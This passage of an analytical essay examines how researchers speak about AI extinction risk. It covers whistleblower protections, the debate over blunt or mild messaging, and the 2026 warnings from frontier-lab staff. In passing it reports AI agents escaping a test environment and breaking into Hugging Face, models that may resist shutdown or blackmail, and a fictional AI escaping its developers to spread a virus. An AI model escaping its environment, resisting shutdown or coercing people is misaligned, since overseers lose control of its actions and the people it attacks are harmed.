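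Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all endorsed the letter, so the anonymous signers were probably not afraid of looking foolish among scientists. Their anonymity is therefore better evidence of pressure from employers than of the stigma described in earlier sections. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have punished anyone, or how many of the signers' colleagues agreed with the letter but were afraid to sign it even anonymously. Two former OpenAI employees withheld their names even though the company had just promised not to touch vested equity, so the promise had not reassured everyone.

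### Whistleblower protection by late 2026

Congress has not yet closed the legal gap that the signatories complained about. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover reports of breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category matters most here because it doesn't require the company to have broken a law. The bill might still not cover a researcher who believes that AI development as a whole has a 10% chance of ending in extinction but can point to no specific danger.

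Twenty-two organisations wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

Several states have acted sooner. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, includes whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. Tam's *United States* describes a narrower Connecticut law focused on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*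 reports that New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to send confidential complaints through a secure website. Confidentiality helps less when only three or four people in a company knew the fact in the complaint. From January 2027, the attorney general will also be able to sue large developers that fail to disclose their safety measures or report incidents.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft, shared privately with members of Congress, would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so whether it would help or hinder critics overall depends on details that Congress has yet to settle.

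Even under a good law, employees would still have to prove why a company dismissed them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone who still works there, because anyone thinking of speaking up can't count on proving retaliation either.

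## The dispute over whether to speak plainly

People who are free to talk about extinction often choose milder words even when they have no contract or equity to protect, many because they think milder words work better. Some people who already consider the risk serious want to state their worst fears plainly to officials, journalists and colleagues, while others prefer to begin with claims that a sceptic can accept or check.

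### The mistakes that specialists saw in 2023

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in May 2024. His last question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. These were the main answers:

| Mistake | Specialists who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
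| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Deferring to a few prominent thinkers | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and governments | 3 |

Four of the specialists thought that some people in the field pushed views that were too extreme or strange. The complaints included Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence that things would go wrong and the protests organised by the campaign group PauseAI. David Krueger, co-author of the 2020 report on existential safety, by contrast, thought people were too scared to use phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and make the concern clear.

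These counts don't show that most of the field wanted milder language. McLean chose interviewees partly for their variety of opinion and partly because he could reach them. Someone who didn't mention communication may have had no complaint about it. Many of the 17 criticised Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, but nobody from there was available for an interview.

The most common complaint also matters for whether outsiders trust the field. Alex Turner, one of the 17 specialists, said that people had relied on long arguments and loose analogies without looking for ways to test them. An outsider who can't check a speaker's claims about the future has to go by the speaker's manner and reputation. Evan Hubinger, another of the specialists, defended MIRI's older theoretical work by saying that researchers then had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

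### Soares's case for courage

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later argued the other side in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He criticises people who fear that superintelligence will kill everyone but talk to politicians about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, because they expect that to be easier to accept. He thinks listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief encourages them to treat it as shameful. Talking about the substitute worry also takes time the speaker could have spent on the real one, and it can make the speaker sound evasive. Soares asks why people who really believed everyone was going to die would propose a law requiring annual reports.

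Soares suspects that speakers confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go down badly". This resembles pluralistic ignorance, except that the speaker misjudges the listeners rather than people who share the belief. He also says that a blunt statement isn't a fair test of his theory if the speaker signals that the idea is weird and shameful. He may be right, but this condition lets him blame any bad reception on the speaker's manner. To test the theory, someone would have to rate the speaker's manner before learning how the listener reacted.

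Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the main problem. A speaker can do this politely and tell a senator that he is free to disagree. Soares does not ask anyone to feign certainty. One of his examples of cowardice is arguing that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the consequences are so large, when the speaker believes the chance is substantial. Critics already distrust this argument, which multiplies a small probability by eight billion lives.

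His evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years. The story shows that advisers can underestimate a politician, but not how often they do, because an official who goes to dinner with people from the AI safety world may already be unusually interested.

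Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies, roughly, to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and a friend of Soares who helped write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill, already mild, had failed to get its message across, since politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He admits that the evidence fits both views.

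A commenter on the essay asked which opponents of the bill would have supported a stronger one, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the later debate. He and his friend were therefore partly arguing about different goals. A drafter who wants this year's bill to become law has good reason to avoid controversy, while someone who thinks no politically possible bill would be enough has more reason to use a bill to change what people talk about.

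### Who would endorse the book

Soares's best evidence came from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. Almost everyone they reached through a slight personal connection, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, also took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book. Soares's friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of which views people could state without seeming extreme.

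Soares also reports that famous people seldom replied when the authors e-mailed them without an introduction, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. The refusals from AI workers matter most for judging the stigma explanation. They have more professional standing at stake than Bernanke does when they discuss AI, so fear for their reputations could explain their silence. But they may also have thought the book was wrong, or had employers who would object to an endorsement.

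Some members of Congress praised the book to Soares privately, but none had agreed to endorse it publicly when he wrote his essay. If they meant what they told him, this is preference falsification. They may instead have been polite to an author and careful with voters, as politicians ordinarily are. Soares was advertising the book in the same essay, but his account is more useful than a list of admirers because it gives details about who refused.

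### The case for milder wording

A commenter called Buck, who gives talks on the subject, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed but objected to Soares's advice to present the danger as obvious. He argued that when a speaker treats a claim as obvious and listeners find it contentious, they may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and may feel less free to say why they disagree. He recommended stating concerns plainly while making clear which ones are harder to accept. He said he finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take their stuff.

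Soares mostly accepted this, but the same discussion shows how easily a bold speaker can claim too much. He wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the subject thought the danger was "really small". A commenter replied that, as they remembered it, Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, had put the chance of doom at around 1%. Soares answered that he had allowed for exceptions. A listener who knows how low superforecasters put the risk might still trust him less on other points.

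Scott Alexander describes the two camps in a review of the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Moderates like him put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30% and want gradual measures, such as more openness from AI companies. They think cautious language keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government. MIRI's leaders, whose estimate he puts at roughly 95–99%, think the public is tired of carefully tested messages and would respond to a clear one. Alexander observes that each camp sincerely holds its position and also happens to think it makes better publicity. This is a reason to be wary of what either camp says about persuasion.

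The two camps would also have to say different things to speak plainly, since a person who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% would be exaggerating if he said that everyone will die. One commenter on Soares's essay, writing from the perspective of someone who puts the chance at 25%, said he couldn't honestly call for AI development to just stop, because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared such a call to that of Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Another commenter replied that many people in his position would like development to stop if it could be done well, but give outsiders the impression that they would prefer it to continue. The first commenter agreed that he had sometimes made that mistake.

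Failed predictions can also damage a speaker's credibility. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is true, but a listener who can't judge the arguments has reason to consider the speaker's record. Soares thinks mild wording can damage credibility too. Somebody who talks only about bioweapons this year may exasperate officials by returning next year to say that everyone is on track to die.

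Alexander gives another reason why a more alarming message may not help. People hear many warnings that would require them to change everything, such as those about falling sperm counts or dying insects, and they usually wait for firmer evidence. Waiting was the right response to warnings about overpopulation, which led governments to forcibly sterilise millions of people to prevent a disaster that never came, but the wrong one in the first weeks of COVID-19. Someone who has learned to ignore such warnings will probably ignore a more alarming one, so Alexander thinks a convincing case would explain why AI deserves different treatment.

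Gates and Burns's test of introductory texts and the later test of campaign messages suggest that milder topics might bring in people who would otherwise stay away, but this is uncertain. A commenter on Soares's essay who had spent about a year at PauseAI had expected people to join over issues such as copyright and become concerned about extinction later. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. The commenter now wants every campaign to lead with the risk of extinction. This is one activist's experience, and the artists might have ignored a message about extinction too.

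Another commenter wanted to go further and publicly condemn the people who build advanced AI as evil. A reader called TsviBT replied that some actions are evil, but that calling a person evil ends conversations and makes it harder for that person to change their mind gradually. Condemning researchers could also discourage the company employees who are best placed to warn the public. Soares's kind of courage doesn't require condemnation, because a speaker can describe the danger without judging anyone's character.

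### How reviewers received the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that AI training, like human evolution, produces drives that differ from its target. Evolution favoured people who had children, yet people use contraception and join monasteries. In the same way, a chatbot trained to keep users talking might end up preferring artificial conversation partners and, once powerful enough, kill the human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to ban further AI progress by treaty and to enforce the ban with military strikes on data centres if necessary, even if a rogue state threatens nuclear war.

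The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with the hundreds of AI experts who warned of extinction in 2023. Their statement gave no probability, so it supports the claim that the danger is serious but not the near-certainty in the title.

Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were mixed. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual, the kind of reaction that advocates of milder wording fear. Another reviewer, quoted in thezvi's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, credited the authors with not avoiding a conclusion that had become unfashionable. The Argument's reviewer, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, thought the only question that mattered about such a claim was whether it was correct.

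Several critics objected to the book's reasoning or writing more than to its bluntness. In *More Was Possible*, Collier writes that the book is more accessible and slightly less condescending than the authors' earlier work, but also significantly less coherent, with premises that the authors don't fully explain. The subtitle of Transformer's *Book Review* calls it a potential wake-up call that is a chore to read. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) thinks the argument depends on points that remain open.

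Alexander called the book impressive and would recommend it to ordinary readers, but he disliked the scenario in the middle, in which an AI called Sable escapes its developers and gives much of humanity cancer with an engineered virus. He thought it read like needlessly dramatic science fiction, and that each twist gave readers another chance to dismiss the whole idea as crazy. He had worked on a rival scenario, AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. He agreed that the military strikes followed from the authors' assumptions, but he would have given them less emphasis, summarising them as standard arms control and moving on, because hostile critics love to quote that part.

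Writers can also make the danger sound ordinary without leaving it out. In *Book Review* (2020), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander compared Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he called "unabashedly a weird book", with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Alexander thought Russell had made the risk from superintelligence not sound weird, and could imagine his own mother nodding along. Russell also had more standing as an AI researcher than Bostrom, a philosopher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the author's standing.

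*More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by thezvi, reports that the book reached eighth place on Apple's nonfiction list and second in Britain. It also became a *New York Times* bestseller. But Soares had asked sympathetic readers to order early to get it onto the lists, so the sales partly reflect how many supporters he already had. The sales also don't measure how many readers changed their minds, or how many would have bought the same book under a milder title.

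To measure how much speaking plainly harms a scientist's standing, researchers would need an experiment in which only the wording changes. They could give two random groups the same article under the same scientist's name, include a sentence about extinction in only one version, and ask readers how competent and trustworthy they find the scientist. The readers would need to include both AI researchers and members of the public, because a sentence that impresses voters might still put off a hiring committee. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured readers' worries rather than their opinion of a scientist.

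### Respectability cascades

In Astral Codex Ten's *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, Alexander summarises his theory of how an unrespectable claim becomes respectable, which he dates to a 2019 post. At first, only people with little standing to lose will state a taboo view openly. An archive entry on the *respectability cascade* reproduces his fuller description from 2021. Everyone attacks these early speakers, but they are "basically still standing" afterwards, so slightly more respectable people dare to say the same thing, and so on until anyone can say it with only minor stigma. His examples include atheism and gay rights.

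In a preference cascade, people voice a view they had kept private once they see others voice it, and those with the least standing to lose speak first. If this theory applies to AI, blunt outsiders can make it easier for moderate insiders to speak, even when the insiders find them embarrassing. The history partly fits, since the worry about AI catastrophe passed from bloggers to professors and then to the heads of AI companies. But the idea did not start with people of low standing, because Alan Turing and I. J. Good, both eminent mathematicians, discussed machines more intelligent than humans decades before the bloggers did.

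Talk of extinction can also become less respectable. Alexander describes how a harmless word becomes a slur once considerate people stop using it, because only people who want to offend still say it. If moderate researchers stop mentioning extinction because they associate it with Yudkowsky, anyone who does mention it will sound more like him. Some people are evidently still embarrassed to be associated with him. When Alexander asks students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in public why they work on AI safety, they credit an adviser. Later, in private, they admit that it was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

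One commenter on Soares's essay attributed the change of mood in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had caused much of the change since then. The order of events could help settle this. It would support Alexander's theory if respected people began to speak up soon after blunter colleagues had done so and kept their standing, in months without an important new model. The spring of 2023 can't separate the two explanations, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the pause letter.

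## The warnings by company researchers in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, employees of frontier companies began saying publicly, under their own names, that AI might kill everyone. Many of their statements have an exact date and even a time, so readers can see who spoke first, who followed and what each had to lose.

### The July letter

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

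On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is research in which AI systems help to build their successors. The signatories wanted to be able to slow this research down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day later, and Willison puts the number at 1,324.

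*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of first-day signatories from the letter's website. The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and at least three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. OpenAI also supported the letter's aim as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

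The signatories had to agree on little, so a signature is almost no guide to the signatory's p(doom), as was also true of the open letter of 2015. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he did not think the present pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell wrote that building machines smarter than people, without knowing how to keep them under control, was "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

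Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 (76%) gave their names. Only one of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 had given their name. This may have more to do with the letters than with the signatories' courage, because the 2024 letter criticised the companies, while the companies' leaders supported the 2026 letter. More surprisingly, 267 people withheld their names from a request their own bosses had endorsed. They may have feared managers or colleagues, or just not wanted strangers to contact them.

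### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his most widely shared post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely believed it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear.

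Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, going by the time stamps. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Others followed within a day:

- Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers".
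- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know his own probability of literal extinction, but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".
- Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were scared, not engaged in "galaxy brained marketing".

Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed with Coxon that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

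Coxon gave no probability, and "could kill us all" is compatible with a 1% chance. Journalists soon combined his deadline with Hubinger's probability. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* refers to a chance of more than 10% "this decade", which ends about six years before Hubinger's deadline.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the company, which he believed was "trying its best". In agreeing about the danger, Hubinger contradicted nobody in charge at Anthropic, whose chief executive also talks about catastrophic risk. Coxon's criticism of the company was professionally riskier, and he made it as he was leaving.

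His claim about softened language is harder to check than his claim about fear. Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" urged people to avoid "doomerism" and criticised "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (quoted by thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*). Amodei evidently thought about tone and preferred a measured one, but he recommended it openly, and this doesn't show that he was more afraid than he admitted. Wang and Turner confirmed that their colleagues were worried, but they didn't confirm that executives disguised it.

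The phrase "the people building AI" is also too broad. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed people in the industry off the record, when they had less reason to watch their words. In an introduction to a conversation with her, Qureshi writes that many researchers expect mass job losses and that "some even think" their technology might kill everyone.

### Amodei's essay and Altman's agreement

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026 (Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*). He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that work on safety can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack.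 He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

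Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the idea but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had already discussed the "need" to slow down in late July.

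Amodei had changed his mind about the remedy more than about the danger. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who wants to keep building can always say that a pause would be more useful later.

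### Interviews on film

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 by early October. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Asked why he stayed, Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

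The 12 are not a representative sample of company staff, as Palisade acknowledges. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. *About Palisade* gives the organisation's aims as informing policymakers about AI risks and slowing potentially dangerous research, so an employee who thought the risk negligible had little reason to take part and would have been an unlikely choice for an interview. The interviews can't show how many of their colleagues agree with what these 12 people were prepared to say on camera.

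Some of what they said was unwelcome to their employers. They told Palisade that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving thought the companies exaggerated their usual reason for not slowing down, which is that any company that stops alone will lose to the others. He thought that "if you’re doing a very dangerous thing", you should just slow down.

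### Why so many people spoke at once

The anonymous answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 provide a baseline.

| Who | Estimate | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous researchers, December 2024 (median) | 10%, including permanent disempowerment | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
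| Geoffrey Hinton, on the BBC in September 2026 | 10% is reasonable | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported |

Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so comparing it directly with the median understates how high it is. Even so, many researchers had already given such numbers out of public view. People inside the companies could have said what they said in September 2026 without being far more worried than their field had been in 2024.

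But the comparison is lenient, because people who volunteer to speak are seldom typical. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If only 2% of them put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, that would be 106 people, many more than replied to Coxon. AI Impacts also probably reached too few people at frontier companies to show which views were typical there.

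A preference cascade would explain the speed. Nothing about AI changed in the 83 minutes between Coxon's post and Hubinger's, but one person had voiced the worry publicly. Wolfe then responded to Hubinger's post, not to Coxon's. Some signatories of the July letter had wanted to start a process like this. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge", and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every company see that the others also want to slow down. The forum post *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* had similarly urged experts to speak so that the public would know how many of them were worried.

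The cascade model fits badly in other respects. It predicts that people with little to lose will speak first, but chief scientists and a chief executive headed the list of signatories in July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. Those who replied to him also may not have been hiding anything. Hubinger and Turner had given interviews as AI safety specialists years earlier, and Hubinger, Wolfe and Coxon had signed the July letter by name. They may have been saying much the same to small audiences until a post with 24 million views gave them a large one, although Zeteo described the replies as if people had been holding their fears in. Checking what each of them had said publicly before 8 September would help to settle this, since a cascade needs people who had previously kept quiet or sounded reassuring.

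New evidence better explains what Amodei and Christiano said, because both said the danger had come closer. Some of the July signatories also wrote about changes in their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written his own code a year earlier, but now he gave instructions to Claude, the company's model, which ran the experiments for him. Walker Smith of Meta called the Hugging Face attack "a clear and undeniable warning sign". But half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more long before 2026, so that year's events explain the urgency of the warnings better than they explain the belief behind them.

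The newsletter Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Coxon was on CNN the next evening, but he could not have counted on so much attention when he resigned, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Those who kept their jobs had less to gain from speaking out than he did, and their companies rewarded people for building models. Thomas's offer to give up his equity is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, because nobody can accept the offer.

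If the companies' interests were behind the openness, staff should have issued warnings that helped their employers and avoided those that hurt them. The July letter and Amodei's essay fit that pattern, since most of what they propose would be done by governments or the whole industry. Coxon's accusation and Irving's advice to stop do not. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence was also awkward for a company about to sell shares. The best explanation is probably that researchers who had been worried for years saw the danger getting closer, and Coxon gave them an occasion to say so. Company interest explains the remedies executives chose much better than it explains what individual researchers said.

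### Advertising, or a bid for favourable rules

Alexander distinguishes three versions of the charge that the warnings serve the companies. The first is that they are hype, meant to imply that a machine capable of killing everyone can also do office work. The second is that they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third is that they are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves.

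The charge is most convincing when it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Even if Amodei believes everything he writes, Anthropic decides which of his beliefs to publicise, when to publicise them and which remedy to attach. As Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, two American companies were far ahead of the rest when Anthropic proposed that the leading companies slow down together. A critic could describe the proposal as a request for a legal cartel. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking competition law, and Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants would be "legally challenging" without government support. He also writes that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

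Audits and evaluators are also a greater burden for small companies. If complying with the rules cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.14% of Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue over the past twelve months, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could find such rules especially hard to meet. Shortly before the July letter, much of the industry signed a separate letter supporting open models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position. It denied ever seeking a ban on open models but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

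This version of the charge is a plausible explanation of why Anthropic prefers certain rules, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In his post of 15 October, Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false". He first says that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned as those with one. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority, and he names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

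This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It doesn't establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", because nobody has asked a representative sample of company staff the same question. Superforecasters have no stake in AI companies either, and their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.4%. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he began his warnings. Alexander also points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If that is a reason to discount LeCun's view, it is also a reason to discount warnings from AI executives.

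Alexander then argues that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Besides Amodei's 2013 debate, he quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI's executives build a coalition of AI companies to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

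This is Alexander's best evidence, because it shows that Amodei did not come up with the idea of coordination between companies to help a share sale in 2026. It is much stronger for Amodei than for the rest of the industry, and Hedley's story suggests that the leaders of a single company had quite different priorities. Amodei was already worried in 2023 but saw little sense in slowing down then, so his worry alone cannot explain why he called for a slowdown three years later. He says he did so because of the evidence, while his critics think he was responding to the market.

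Alexander's last argument is that the plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". Big Technology writes that if the warnings are a marketing attempt, they are "a massive failure", because politicians have used them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations.

That is a strong answer to the idea that the warnings are advertisements. It is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can benefit from rules that are adopted as it drafted them, and Anthropic's proposed federal law would override some of the states' own rules. Warnings also carry little risk for a company while strict rules remain unlikely, and President Trump had refused to slow anything down. Companies sometimes do things that turn out to be against their interests, so they may have planned to benefit from the warnings even if the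 plan failed.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models may "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail, and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also counts Amodei's reputation among its risks.

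The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence of fear. American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and shareholders can sue if a company omits an important one, so lawyers have reason to list everything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's. But the section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, draws a comparison with SpaceX's section, which it puts at 38 pages.

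According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic states that concerns about existential risk have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others. This wording attributes the concerns to unnamed people and leaves open whether the company shares them, whereas Hubinger had written "we really do earnestly believe" seven weeks earlier. thezvi finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot", and he thinks Anthropic wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. This supports Coxon's claim about careful phrasing, although lawyers would probably have toned the language down whatever the executives believed. The muted language also counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising, since a company that used extinction to sell itself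 would be unlikely to play it down to investors.

The conflict over Anthropic's plans is sharper. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". But on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, achieving recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

The warnings may have worried some buyers. When a draft leaked in September, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quoted Trevor Noren, an investment analyst. He said that misbehaving models could stop the company from growing and that small investors had "every reason to question that path". Despite the warnings, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice what private investors had last agreed to.

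### Objections to the tone

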